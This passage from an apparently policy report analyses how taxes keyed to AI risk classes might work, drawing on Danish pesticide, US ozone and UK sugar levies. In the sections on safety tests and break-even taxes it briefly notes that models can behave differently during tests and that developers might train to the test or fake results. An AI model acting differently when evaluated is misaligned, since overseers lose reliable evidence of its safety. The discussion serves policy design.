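An error rate of that size may be tolerable in a study, but at the rates above, each company with $20 million in sales and an unclear risk class would not know whether it owed $1 million or nothing. The researchers' answer also had no financial consequences for the start-ups. If a tax depended on it, companies would probably dispute many of the easy cases.

### The developers' own levels

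Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published scales that rank models by their dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Each company promises stronger safeguards for models at higher levels. These levels match people's worries about the most advanced AI more closely than the EU's categories do, and a tax could adopt them.

But each company wrote its own scale and grades its own models, so a tax based on the levels would penalize companies for grading cautiously. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards of its third safety level because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. If the third level had carried a $50 million tax, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to place the model at a lower level. A government could write a common scale and have outsiders apply it,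 but it would then have to create a new system of classes instead of adopting an existing one.

The levels also describe what a model could do before its developer adds safeguards, so two developers with equally capable models would pay the same tax even if one had strong safeguards and the other had almost none.

### Results on safety tests

Faivre and Cen propose lowering or waiving the tax on systems that do well on set tests, which would reward safer design directly. The tax would then fall mostly on systems that missed a public standard, making it more precise than a general tax on profits.

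They call the design fragile because somebody has to choose the right tests and pass marks, keep both up to date, and watch for companies that train to the test. Suppose models are exempt if they score at least 90 per cent on a test of refusing dangerous requests, and three models score 60, 75 and 92. Only the third is exempt. Two years later all three might score 98, either because they had become safer or because their developers had learned what was on the test. Nobody would then pay, and the tax would no longer favour any of the models until officials wrote a harder test. Models can also behave differently during tests, and a fixed pass mark gives developers a reason to aim just above it.

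In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel propose escalating tax penalties for companies that fail to comply with safety requirements. This avoids rewarding a company for a single good score, but officials would still need a reliable way to tell which companies had complied.

### Denmark's pesticide tax

Governments have taxed more dangerous products more heavily before, with partly encouraging results. In 1996 Denmark introduced a pesticide tax set as a percentage of the price. New pesticides usually cost more than old ones, so buyers paid more tax on them even when they did less damage. In July 2013 the government replaced this with a tax on each product's "load", a score for its potential harm to health and the environment.

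*Evaluering af den differentierede pesticidafgift* (2018), an evaluation led by Miljøstyrelsen, Denmark's environmental protection agency, describes the three parts of the score. The first part, health, reflects the danger to the person spraying, and officials derive it from the product's hazard statements. The second part combines how slowly the chemical breaks down in soil, how much it builds up in food chains and how easily it reaches groundwater. The third uses 11 measures of how poisonous the chemical is to wildlife, including birds, bees, earthworms and fish.

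Farmers paid 107 kroner for each unit of load in each part, plus 50 kroner per kilogram of active substance regardless of load. The tax on a kilogram of pure active substance was therefore 371 kroner if it scored 1 on all three parts and about 82 kroner if it scored 0.1 on all three. The officials chose rates that they expected to cut the total load by about 40 per cent, without trying to estimate what a unit of load costs society. Baumol and Oates had recommended much the same approach. Nielsen reports in *The Danish pesticide tax* that the average tax rate rose by 125 per cent.

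The government had announced the change years in advance, and farmers stocked up, especially on the products facing the biggest tax increases. Nearly all the pesticide they bought in 2013 was taxed under the old system. The figures below come from the 2018 evaluation, which recalculated the earlier years using updated scores.

| Year | Load per hectare, pesticides sold | Load per hectare, pesticides used | Average treatments per field, pesticides used |
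|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 3.34 | 2.49 | 2.39 |
| 2012 | 5.36 | 2.56 | 2.50 |
| 2013 | 3.85 | 2.40 | 2.49 |
| 2014 | 1.64 | 2.64 | 2.71 |
| 2015 | 2.06 | 2.42 | 2.85 |
| 2016 | 1.40 | 2.21 | 2.96 |

Sales figures show that the load fell by 58 per cent in five years, well beyond the target, but farmers' spraying reports show a fall of only 11 per cent, partly because farmers were still using up their stocks. They were also spraying about a quarter more, but with less harmful products. Early on, in CPH Post's *Farmers using less pesticide* (2014), the environment minister took a 29 per cent drop in purchases as a sign that the tax was working, but thought it too soon to celebrate because farmers had been hoarding.

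*Evaluering af den omlagte pesticidafgift* (Nielsen, Pedersen and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,900 Danish farms from 2012 to 2017. The average pesticide load per hectare fell by 16 per cent, while the number of treatments rose by 16 per cent. The load fell on 62 per cent of the farms and rose on 37 per cent. In a survey of nearly 600 of the farmers, 46 per cent said they had changed products substantially, mainly because of prices, and 18 per cent said they had done so for other reasons. The researchers had no untaxed group for comparison, so they attribute the fall to the tax only cautiously.

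The longer record looks better. Miljøstyrelsen's *Bekæmpelsesmiddelstatistik 2024* (2026) puts the load from pesticides used in 2023–24 at 43 per cent below the level of 2010–11, although farmers were using slightly more active substance per hectare. Measured from the recalculated figure for 2010–11, the fall is about 35 per cent. Either would be a substantial reduction, but the tax does not account for all of it. Regulators banned some products during those years, and weather, pests and the choice of crops affect how much farmers spray. A ban can even raise the load. After Denmark banned a potato fungicide in 2023, farmers used more of several others.

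The government raised the charge on load again in April 2023 and cut the charge per kilogram. Farmers anticipated this change too. The load of pesticides sold in 2022 was the highest since 2013, and the agency thinks stockpiling of a few products was one reason.

The tax also had a side effect that the score does not capture, a shift towards weedkillers that work in tiny doses and so attract little tax. Their share of weedkiller sales, excluding glyphosate, rose from 20–25 per cent to about 35 per cent. If farmers rely on them too heavily, weeds may become resistant. Officials had partly foreseen this, and the flat charge per kilogram was meant to narrow the price gap. But that charge fell hardest on an insecticide that organic farmers are allowed to use, made from rapeseed oil and a chrysanthemum extract, adding 405 kroner per treatment.

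### The American tax on ozone-depleting chemicals

The United States used a simpler set of weights. In 1990 it began taxing chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The tax on each pound is a base amount multiplied by the chemical's ozone-depletion factor, according to the statute (*26 USC 4681*, reproduced by OpenJurist). *Understanding excise ozone depleting chemicals* explains that the factor compares the ozone lost when one kilogram of the chemical disperses with the loss from one kilogram of CFC-11. CFC-11 therefore has a factor of 1, while methyl chloroform, a solvent, has a factor of 0.1. At the 1995 base amount of $5.35, the tax was $5.35 on a pound of CFC-11 and about 54 cents on a pound of methyl chloroform.

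Even the tax's first base amount, $1.37, was about twice the price of the product, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *CFC Phaseout*. Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*, written for the Internal Revenue Service, reports that companies sold or used 375 million pounds of the taxed chemicals in 1993 and 135 million in 1995, a fall of 64 per cent.

Dividing the tax companies paid on these chemicals by the base amount gives a rough total weighted by damage to the ozone layer, though some uses were taxed at reduced rates. That total fell by about 61 per cent, almost as much as the number of pounds did. Danish farmers had switched to milder products on the taxed list and sprayed more, while American companies cut their use of the listed chemicals and turned to substitutes outside the list, many of which did far less damage to the ozone layer.

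Congress had also made it harder to avoid the tax by buying early. Whenever the rate rose, companies with stocks of the chemicals owed the difference between the old rate and the new one. Stocks still grew by 35 per cent during 1993 and another 7 per cent during 1994, because companies were preparing for a production ban starting in January 1996.

That ban makes it hard to say how much the tax achieved. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had already limited these chemicals. In 1990, according to a Clinton White House report, governments agreed on a complete phase-out in industrialised countries by 2000. American law brought the end of CFC production forward to 1996. Boroshok points out that limits on production would have raised prices without any tax, and that the tax took money that would otherwise have gone to the producers. When a limit holds production below what buyers want at the taxed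 price, slightly raising or lowering the tax doesn't change the quantity. Production fell faster than the Protocol required, which Boroshok attributes to the stricter American law and the industry's new substitutes.

### Why chemicals are easier to weight

An AI model's risk can change after it is assessed, because the developer can update the model the next day and a customer can put it to a use that nobody assessed. A pound of CFC-11, by contrast, can destroy the same amount of ozone whoever releases it and however long ago a laboratory tested it.

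The ozone factors also measure how much more ozone one chemical destroys than another, so ten pounds of methyl chloroform count as one pound of CFC-11. Risk classes only rank systems, and nobody has worked out whether a high-risk hiring tool does as much harm as two ordinary chatbots or two hundred. A legislature that taxed one class at five times the rate of another would therefore be choosing that ratio arbitrarily.

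The Danish index combines measurement with political judgment. A chemical's toxicity to fish is a laboratory result, but charging the same 107 kroner for a unit of health load as for a unit of environmental load was a political choice. Miljøstyrelsen stresses that the index does not measure damage, since it does not record whether the chemical ever reached a person or an animal. So a tax with debatable weights can apparently do some good, as long as the weights are based on properties that two laboratories can measure and agree on. AI has few such properties so far. The closest, such as opaque serial depth, describe how a system is built much more than the harm it does.

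Denmark cannot calculate a load for pesticides made from microbes, so it taxes them at 3 per cent of their value instead, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Load tax related to plant protection products*. An AI tax could use a similar fallback for systems that nobody can classify, but a low rate would encourage companies to make their systems hard to classify.

### Who would assign the class

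Denmark also had an advantage because regulators there must approve a pesticide before a company can sell it, and the tax scores come from the information they hold on approved products. Most AI systems in Europe and the United States need no approval before they go on sale, and under the AI Act developers usually decide for themselves whether a system is high-risk. An American tax would need an agency to classify systems by risk. The Internal Revenue Service could collect the money, but it has no particular skill in judging AI, so the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be a more natural choice to classify them.

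The ozone tax suggests one way to reduce the work of classifying systems. For imported goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, the Internal Revenue Service published a table with a standard quantity of chemical for each product. Importers paid less if they could show that the true quantity was lower. An AI tax could likewise put every system of a certain kind in a high risk class and let developers prove that theirs belonged in a lower one. Developers, who know most about their systems, would bear the cost of proof, but a small developer might pay the higher tax because it could not afford to produce the evidence.

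Faivre and Cen offer a shortcut for deciding which companies count as AI companies, a question that comes before risk class. A company that advertised an AI product would be taxed as an AI company, which would also give companies less reason to exaggerate their use of AI. Marketing claims might also help in judging how capable a system is, because developers like to advertise capability, but they would not help in judging safety, because developers rarely advertise their systems' risks.

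### What US law allows

Congress has broad power to tax, but the Supreme Court has sometimes ruled that a tax was really a penalty. In 1919 Congress imposed a tax of 10 per cent of a year's net profits on companies that employed children below certain ages. The Court struck it down in *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co.* (1922). A company owed the full 10 per cent whether it had employed one child for a day or 500 for a year, and it owed nothing if it had not known that the child was under age. Labor Department officials could inspect the workplace. The Court concluded from these features that the tax was a penalty for breaking a rule about child labour, which it then thought Congress had no power to regulate.

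In *NFIB v. Sebelius* in 2012, the Supreme Court upheld the payment that the Affordable Care Act required from many people without health insurance. The Act called the payment a penalty, but the Court accepted it as a tax because it cost most people far less than insurance, it did not depend on intent to do wrong, and the Internal Revenue Service collected it in the ordinary way.

A 5 per cent tax on revenue from high-risk AI would look much more like the 2012 payment than the 1919 tax. A charge of a tenth of a developer's entire profit for knowingly releasing one model that failed a safety test would look like the 1919 tax. Eyal and Arbel's escalating penalties could resemble either, depending on their size and what triggered them. The distinction matters less than it did in 1922, because Congress can now regulate most interstate business directly. A court that refused to treat a charge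 on AI companies as a tax might still uphold it as a regulation of commerce.

Senate procedure may be the greater obstacle. Most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, but a budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, which Faivre and Cen count as an advantage of taxation. Under the Byrd rule, however, senators can have a provision removed from such a bill if the provision's effect on the budget is merely incidental to its other effects.

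The ozone tax is an encouraging precedent, because Congress passed it in a 1989 reconciliation act. It raised $757 million in 1993 and required little more than a list of chemicals and their factors. A tax on AI risk classes would probably also need testing rules, reporting duties and an agency to oversee them, and these parts are the most likely to violate the Byrd rule. In 2025, Republicans tried to use reconciliation to exempt gun silencers from both a $200 federal tax and a registration requirement. The Senate's parliamentarian objected, and the final act cut the tax to zero but kept the registration requirement. Similarly, in 2017 Congress cut the payment for going without health insurance to zero but kept the legal requirement to have it.

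Congress could therefore probably set tax rates for existing classes by a simple majority, but it might need 60 votes in the Senate to create the classes. A very effective tax would also be harder to pass by simple majority. If budget forecasters expected nearly every developer to move to the untaxed class, they would predict little revenue, and the tax's effect on the budget would look incidental.

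### Harms that perhaps should not have a price

The EU classes many uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, as high-risk partly because they can violate people's rights. Faivre and Cen object to taxing discrimination and loss of privacy because a company could then weigh a violation against the expected profit like any other expense. This objection would hold even if someone found a way to measure these harms. Faivre and Cen also argue that for some victims the loss is so much larger than any feasible payment that a tax would trivialise it.

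There is some evidence that putting a price on breaking a moral rule can weaken the rule. When a group of Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. Many of them apparently saw the fine as the price of extra child care. AI developers differ from parents, and a large tax would deter more than a small fine, but a company that paid the tax could easily come to see discrimination as something it had paid for.

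The chemical taxes avoided much of this problem because they were added to prohibitions. Denmark taxes only pesticides it has already approved as posing no unacceptable risk, and American companies could not exceed the limits on CFC production by paying more tax. A tax on hiring software could work the same way. Discrimination would stay illegal, rejected applicants could still sue, and the tax would cover the risk that remained in lawful use. The objection is much stronger when a tax replaces a prohibition. Senate procedure makes that a real possibility, because a majority without the 60 votes to ban a practice might settle for taxing it.

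## Who ends up paying

An AI developer that has to pay a tax may recover some of the money by charging its customers more. Economists call the final split of the cost the tax's incidence, and the share that reaches buyers as a higher price the pass-through. Incidence is mostly a question of fairness when a legislature only wants revenue, but it also affects whether a tax succeeds in getting developers to build different systems, because developers respond to the profit they stand to lose.

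### How buyers and sellers split a tax

In a competitive market, the side that can more easily cut back its buying or selling pays less of the tax. Economists measure this with elasticities. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers cut their output when the price they receive falls by 1 per cent.

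Suppose the supply elasticity is 3, the demand elasticity is 1.1, and the government imposes a tax equal to 1 per cent of the price. If the price to buyers rises by *b* per cent, sellers receive (1 − *b*) per cent less than before. Buyers then cut their purchases by 1.1 × *b* per cent, and sellers cut their output by 3 × (1 − *b*) per cent. The price settles where the two cuts are equal, since otherwise sellers would have unsold output or customers they couldn't serve. Solving 1.1*b* = 3(1 − *b*) gives *b* = 3/4.1, or about 0.73. Buyers pay 73 per cent of the tax, sellers pay 27 per cent, and sales fall by 0.8 per cent. For any small tax, the rule is

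buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Buyers and sellers share the tax in the same way whichever of them legally owes it. If sellers can expand or shrink without changing their cost per unit, the supply elasticity is in effect infinite and buyers pay the whole tax. AI companies may come close to this over several years by renting more or fewer chips. During a chip shortage they can't adjust much, and a supply elasticity of 0.5 would cut the buyers' share to 31 per cent.

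The leading AI developers have some power to set their own prices, so the competitive rule is only a starting point. Weyl and Fabinger (2013), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, extended it to markets with few sellers, where the shape of the demand curve matters as well as the elasticity. For example, a monopolist with a cost of $20 a unit might sell 100 units at a price of zero and one fewer for every dollar it charges. It earns most by charging $60, and a tax of $10 a unit raises the price by half the tax, to $65. If instead every 1 per cent rise in price reduces sales by 2 per cent, the monopolist earns most by charging twice its cost, and the same tax raises the price by twice the tax, from $40 to $60. Nobody knows the shape of the demand curve for AI well enough to say which case is closer.

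If serving one more customer costs a company nothing, the company bears a tax on its revenue itself. The price that brings in the most revenue before a 3 per cent tax also brings in the most after it, so the company has no reason to change its price. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* raises this possibility for companies such as Google and Facebook. This reasoning fits AI less well, because every answer uses computing power that the developer has to pay for.

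### How customers respond to AI prices

The 1.1 in the example comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open model at different prices, so the economists could compare prices while holding the model's quality constant. A host whose price rose by 1 per cent sold about 1.11 per cent fewer tokens.

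A tax on all AI would need a different estimate of demand elasticity, because customers couldn't avoid the tax by buying the same model from another host. They could only pay more or use less. Demirer and colleagues think the market-wide elasticity is substantially smaller. If it were 0.5, the buyers' share of the tax in the example would rise from 73 to 86 per cent.

Even as a measure of competition between hosts, an elasticity of 1.11 looks low. A seller facing that elasticity would make the most profit by charging about ten times its cost, which seems implausible for hosts with as many as 20 rivals. The estimate is based on day-to-day price changes, and customers probably respond more over several months. Some of the measured response may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers, since it can choose a host for them, partly by price.

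*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, also describes overall demand as inelastic, meaning that use changes by a smaller percentage than price. Businesses with critical tasks pay high prices, while hobbyists tend to choose cheap models.

Customers do not switch models easily just to save money. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models, which only the developer and its partners can offer, handled about 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens at six times the average price of open ones. Some of that price gap reflects quality, but Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90 per cent cheaper than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Fradkin reported in *Demand for LLMs* (2025) that apps commonly use several models. Using records from Microsoft's cloud service, Demirer and colleagues later found that about half of firms use more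 than one model in a month, but that most of those firms put over 90 per cent of their use on a single model.

Customers switch much faster for a better model. None of OpenRouter's ten most popular models in December 2025 were on sale that February. A developer that made its model worse to avoid a tax could therefore lose more customers than one that charged a few per cent extra.

A small uniform tax would also be hard to notice among other price changes. According to Demirer and colleagues, the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. At that rate, the price drops 3 per cent about every three days.

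### What happened with digital services taxes

The closest precedents for a tax on AI revenue are digital services taxes, which several countries charge on the local revenue of large internet companies. The rate is 2 per cent in Britain and 3 per cent in France, Italy and Spain, the same as the revenue charge in the House token tax bill. Governments meant the companies to bear these taxes, but the companies have passed much of the cost on to their customers.

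Google adds a surcharge to advertisers' bills. In the company's example, Google bills €105 to an advertiser that spends €100 on ads in Austria, where the tax is 5 per cent. Google's *Country-specific fees in Display & Video 360*, which covers one of its advertising services, lists surcharges of 2 per cent for Britain and 3 per cent for Spain. The surcharges for France and Italy will rise to 3 per cent in January 2027. Advertisers may not bear the whole cost, though, because they buy many of these ads at auction and can bid less to make up for the surcharge.

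Amazon first raised the fees it charges outside sellers. In October 2024 it lowered them and added a separate "digital services fee", according to a company statement reposted in the forum thread *Digital service fee*. Amazon puts the new fee at 12 pence on a £15 item with £5.55 in other fees. ChannelX's *Amazon UK Digital Services Fee changes* (2026) complains that a tax on internet giants has become a cost to small retailers. When Canada announced that it would repeal its tax, Amazon stopped charging the fee there and promised refunds, according to its notice *Digital services fee no longer charged in Canada, effective August 15*.

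In 2020 Apple deducted the British, French and Italian digital taxes from app developers' proceeds and left App Store prices unchanged, according to iMore's *Apple updating App Store prices to follow changes in tax*. Meta said it had absorbed the taxes until 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Hikes Fees for Advertisers to Cover Europe’s Digital Taxes* (2026) reports that it planned to start charging advertisers "location fees" that July. A rich company can evidently bear a tax of this size for years, so a study done soon after the taxes began would have missed Meta's later move to charge advertisers.

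*Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2026) found that Amazon raised its fees by roughly the amount of the tax in most of the countries studied, and that sellers passed most of the increase on to shoppers. An earlier version (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2025) put the average rise in fees at only about half the tax. It compared Amazon's storage and delivery fees in four countries that had the tax with those in Germany, which did not. Fees rose by more than the tax in Britain, by the full amount in France and Spain, and hardly at all in Italy.

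They then compared the prices of identical products sold by outside sellers, whose fees the tax covers, and by Amazon itself, whose direct sales are exempt. Outside Italy, the extra amount shoppers paid was 1.1 to 2.7 times the tax Amazon owed. The economists suggest that sellers rounded prices up and that Amazon raised other fees too. A ratio as high as 2.7 casts doubt on the exact size of the effect, but it seems clear that prices rose. The British Treasury's own review acknowledged "some evidence" of higher consumer prices, according to City AM's *Big Tech pays up as Reeves keeps digital tax*.

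Outside sellers raised their prices even though Amazon sold the same products without the tax. The fee was pennies on a £15 item, so few shoppers had much reason to switch. A tax difference between AI models could affect customers just as little if it were equally small.

Taxing profits instead of revenue would not guarantee that the company bears the cost. *Global spillovers of taxation in the online advertising market* reports that higher corporate tax rates on Facebook had a sizeable effect on advertising prices, because the platform offered fewer ads to advertisers in countries that taxed it more.

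### Why the differential steers and the average does not

Suppose a developer with an opaque model sells 100 million units of service a year at $10 each, where a unit is a million tokens. Computing costs $6 a unit, so the developer makes $400 million. The government then taxes every model $1 a unit, and every developer raises its price to $11. Sales fall only slightly, say by 5 per cent, because no rival is cheaper. The developer still earns $4 a unit, but on 95 million units, for a total of $380 million. Switching to an interpretable model would not recover any of the lost $20 million, because the tax would be the same.

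Now suppose that only opaque models owe the $1, and that the developer's rivals sell interpretable models at $10. If the developer raises its price to $11, it may lose a quarter of its customers and make $300 million. If it stays at $10, it keeps all its customers but earns only $3 a unit, which also comes to $300 million. If it charges $10.50, it loses an eighth of its customers and makes slightly more, $306 million. The tax therefore costs it at least $94 million a year, which it could avoid by switching to an interpretable design. It will switch if its safety cost gap, the profit it gives up by doing so, is below $94 million.

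Loyal customers give a developer only a limited ability to pass on a tax, because a company that could charge a dollar more without losing many sales would normally be doing so already.

A developer can gain by switching even if it has no untaxed rivals at first. Suppose all developers have opaque models when the tax begins, and all charge $11. Customers pay the entire tax, and each developer makes $380 million. The first developer to switch can keep charging $11 but no longer owes the $1 tax, so it makes $475 million before the cost of switching. As others follow, competition pushes the price back down, and any developer still selling an opaque model is in the same position as the one that faced untaxed rivals.

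If developers pass most of a targeted tax on to customers, that can help the tax work, because a higher price on opaque models gives customers a reason to choose interpretable ones. Companies also passed on much of the digital services taxes, but this doesn't show that a targeted tax would fail, since those taxes offered no lower rate for a better design. Developers would need to expect the difference in tax rates to last, though, because a redesign may take years to pay for itself.

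Developers may also be slow to change prices. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models usually keep their launch price as long as they are on sale. A developer might therefore absorb a new tax until it releases its next model, unless it adds a surcharge as Google did.

### Developers without profits, prices or control over the design

Like Avi-Yonah's tax on income, a surcharge or ordinary tax credit based on profit would have little effect on the unprofitable labs that Ramzanali lists, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A refundable credit would avoid this problem because the government pays it out in cash even if a lab owes no tax.

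These labs would owe a revenue tax whether or not they could afford it. A 3 per cent tax would add $300 million to the $2 billion loss of a lab with revenue of $10 billion and costs of $12 billion, while a rival with the same revenue and $3 billion of profit would lose a tenth of that profit. If the tax applied only to opaque models, each company could save $300 million by switching to interpretable ones, so the lack of profit would not weaken the incentive.

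Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may have no seller to tax. When a company hosts one for paying customers, the government can tax the host, but the host did not design the model. Competition between hosts keeps prices close to cost, so hosts would pass most of the tax on to users. A lower tax on more interpretable open models could still lead hosts and users to choose them. But the developer of a less interpretable model may earn nothing from hosts or users, so the tax would affect it only by reducing the number of people who use its model. Someone who ran the model on their own computer would owe no tax on its use.

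A flat tax per token would also fall much harder on open models because they are cheap. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens adds 5 per cent to a price of $10 but 50 per cent to a price of $1. Unless a legislature wanted to discourage open models, it would do better to set the tax as a percentage of the price.

Many small firms adapt a larger company's model and cannot change how it works inside. Faivre and Cen point out that deciding whether to tax the developer, the business using the model or the data centre's owner requires considering who would bear the cost and whose incentives would change. If the aim is a more interpretable model, it is usually right to tax the original developer. Small firms would still pay some of the tax through higher token prices, but those prices would encourage them to choose a different supplier.

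Taxing the revenue of both a model's developer and the firms that build on it would tax part of a small firm's sales twice. If a firm buys $1 million of tokens and sells its finished product for $1.5 million, a 3 per cent tax takes $30,000 from the developer and $45,000 from the firm. A large company that did everything itself would owe only the $45,000. The Tax Foundation makes this objection to digital services taxes, which it argues penalise specialisation. A government could let the firm deduct the tax its supplier had already paid, or tax only the original developer. But if the firm's own changes made the model more dangerous, a tax on the original developer would not cover the added risk.

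Even a well-designed tax differential can have less effect on a lab whose investors expect enormous future profits. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* argues that the flat price per token that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge software developers is a sign that they put growth ahead of short-term profit. Such a lab might pay the tax with its investors' money, without raising its price or changing its opaque design.

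The safety cost gap for such a lab includes future profits as well as this year's. Suppose investors believe that an opaque design raises the lab's chance of winning a market worth $1 trillion by one percentage point. That extra chance is worth $10 billion to them, so a tax difference of $100 million a year for ten years would not change their minds. A tax large enough to change them might bankrupt a smaller developer whose investors were less optimistic.

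## When a tax changes what gets built

Suppose an opaque design earns a developer $60 million a year more than an interpretable one. If assessors never made mistakes, any tax on opaque systems above this safety cost gap would change the developer's choice. But assessors do make mistakes, which shrink the difference between the taxes the developer expects on the two designs.

### The break-even tax

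Say the assessors wrongly flag 20 per cent of interpretable systems as opaque and miss 20 per cent of the opaque ones. If the tax is $100 million, a developer expects to pay $80 million on an opaque system, because the assessors catch only four in five. It expects to pay $20 million on an interpretable one, because of the false alarms. The difference is $60 million, which only just matches the gap, so the tax must exceed $100 million to change the choice. In general, a developer that cares only about expected profit switches when

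tax > safety cost gap ÷ (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)

If both error rates were 5 per cent, the break-even tax would be about $67 million. If both were 40 per cent, it would be $300 million. A developer that had switched would then still expect to owe $120 million, and might well drop the product instead. Once the two rates add up to 100 per cent, the assessors flag both designs equally often, so no tax is high enough to make switching worthwhile.

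Repeating the test helps if the errors are independent. Taking the majority verdict of three assessors would then cut each error rate from 20 to about 10 per cent and lower the break-even tax to about $76 million. But assessors who rely on the same flawed test will probably make the same mistakes.

Instead of redesigning its system or paying the tax, the developer could keep the opaque design and fake the test result, as some carmakers have done with emissions tests. If a faked system passes as often as an interpretable one, the developer expects the same tax on both, so it compares only the $60 million gap with the cost of faking. If faking costs $30 million, it will fake, and a higher tax won't change that decision.

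A higher tax does help if the assessors flag fakes more often than they flag honest systems. Suppose they flag 40 per cent of fakes. The developer's expected costs, in millions of dollars, are then:

| Tax | Keep the opaque design and pay | Keep it and fake the result | Switch to the interpretable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| 100 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| 200 | 160 | 110 | 100 |

The developer pays when the tax is $50 million, fakes when it is $100 million and switches when it is $200 million. Faking becomes the cheapest option at $75 million and stops being the cheapest at $150 million. To get a real redesign, the tax must therefore also satisfy

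tax > (safety cost gap − cost of faking) ÷ (chance of flagging a fake − false alarm rate)

which here is 30 ÷ 0.2, or $150 million. A legislature that used only the first formula would set the tax a little above $100 million, and every developer in this position would fake.

### A tax that changed the recipe

Britain's Soft Drinks Industry Levy is probably the clearest case of a tax that changed a product and not just its price. *Reductions in sugar sales from soft drinks in the UK* describes it as the world's first soft drink tax with several tiers designed to make manufacturers change their recipes. The government announced it in March 2016 and began charging it in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers pay 24 pence a litre on drinks with more than 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18 pence on drinks with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing on drinks with less. Pure fruit juice, milk-based drinks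 and small producers are exempt. Irn-Bru's maker cut the drink's sugar from 10.3 to 4.7 grams per 100 millilitres, which avoided a levy of 48 pence on each two-litre bottle.

Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, collected about 210,000 observations of drinks on supermarket websites between September 2015 and February 2019. Before the announcement, 51.7 per cent of the drinks the levy could apply to were above the 5-gram threshold. By February 2019 only 15.4 per cent were, 33.8 percentage points lower than if the earlier trend had continued. Manufacturers made much of this change around the time the levy began. The share was 19.5 points below the trend seven weeks before the start and 30.7 points below it seven weeks after.

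The researchers ran the same analysis on exempt drinks and saw little sign of an effect. Exempt drinks ended 7.9 points below their earlier trend, but even if a fall of that size would have happened without the levy, about 26 points of the fall in taxed drinks remain. Some of the improvement in supermarkets' own brands would have happened anyway. *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages* notes that Tesco and Asda had announced plans to cut sugar before they knew of the levy. This fits Scarborough and colleagues' finding that own-brand drinks ended only 9.4 points below trend, compared with 43.5 points for other brands.

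The change lasted for at least two years. *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy* (Luick, Bandy and colleagues, 2024) followed one supermarket's range until March 2020. Of 87 drinks that started in the highest tier, 39 moved below the threshold and 13 moved to the lower tier. Only 3 of 175 equally sugary exempt drinks fell below 8 grams of sugar.

Both studies count products on sale, so a drink that hardly anyone buys gets the same weight as Coca-Cola. Public Health England, a government agency, found that the average sugar content of the drinks people bought fell by 29 per cent between 2015 and 2018, though it did not subtract the earlier trend. A voluntary sugar-reduction programme and a publicity campaign ran at the same time and may have contributed to the fall.

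Manufacturers already knew how to make drinks that fell below the threshold. Nearly half the drinks the levy could apply to were below it before the announcement, many of them diet versions of famous brands. The method mostly involved sweeteners, and Luick and colleagues found that the share of drinks within the levy's scope that contained sweeteners rose from 73 to 80 per cent. The levy does not depend on sweetener content, so it gave manufacturers no reason to limit it.

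### Fuel prices and the direction of invention

Building interpretable AI as capable as today's best models would take a good deal of invention, so taxes that change what companies research may be a closer comparison. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) studied car patents from 3,412 companies and individual inventors between 1986 and 2005. They classed patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents for combustion engines as dirty. To screen out trivial patents, they counted only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States.

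Fuel prices differ between countries largely because fuel taxes differ, and each carmaker sells in a different mix of countries. The economists therefore calculated a separate fuel price for each company, based on where it had sought patents before the study period. If a company had filed 20 patents in America and 10 in Germany, American prices made up about two-thirds of the weighting. A company facing a 10 per cent higher fuel price filed about 10 per cent more clean patents and 6 per cent fewer dirty ones.

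Companies also tended to continue with what they had done before. A 10 per cent larger stock of past dirty patents was associated with about 5.6 per cent more new ones. Because the world started with far more dirty knowledge than clean, a small rise in fuel prices made little difference in the economists' simulation. Prices would have had to rise by 40 per cent in about 2005, and stay there, for clean knowledge to catch up by 2020. With a 10 per cent rise, it would have caught up only after 2030.

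The result for clean patents is less secure than these figures suggest. When the economists tried two other statistical methods on smaller samples, they found no significant link between fuel prices and clean patents with either, though higher prices were still linked to fewer dirty ones. The result also depends partly on what counts as clean, since the effect lost significance when they moved hybrid cars out of the clean category and counted them as improvements to combustion engines.

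Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, studied the effect of a price on carbon itself. Since 2005 the European Union has required large power stations and factories to hold a tradable permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The scheme exempts small plants, and many companies that own only small plants are as big as the companies it covers. The economists matched 3,428 regulated companies with 4,373 unregulated ones in the same countries and industries, with similar sales, ages and patent records. They compared how each group's patenting changed from 2000–2004 to 2005–2009.

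The matched regulated companies filed 316 low-carbon patents in the later period, 84 (36.2 per cent) more than the economists would have expected without the scheme. If the effect was the same for all 5,568 regulated companies in the data, the scheme led to 183 extra patents, an increase of 9.1 per cent. The percentage is lower because the unmatched companies file many more patents each, while the estimated effect is at most two extra patents per company. The increase is less than 1 per cent of all low-carbon patents at the European Patent Office. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no clear effect on 12,000 other companies that probably supply or buy the technology.

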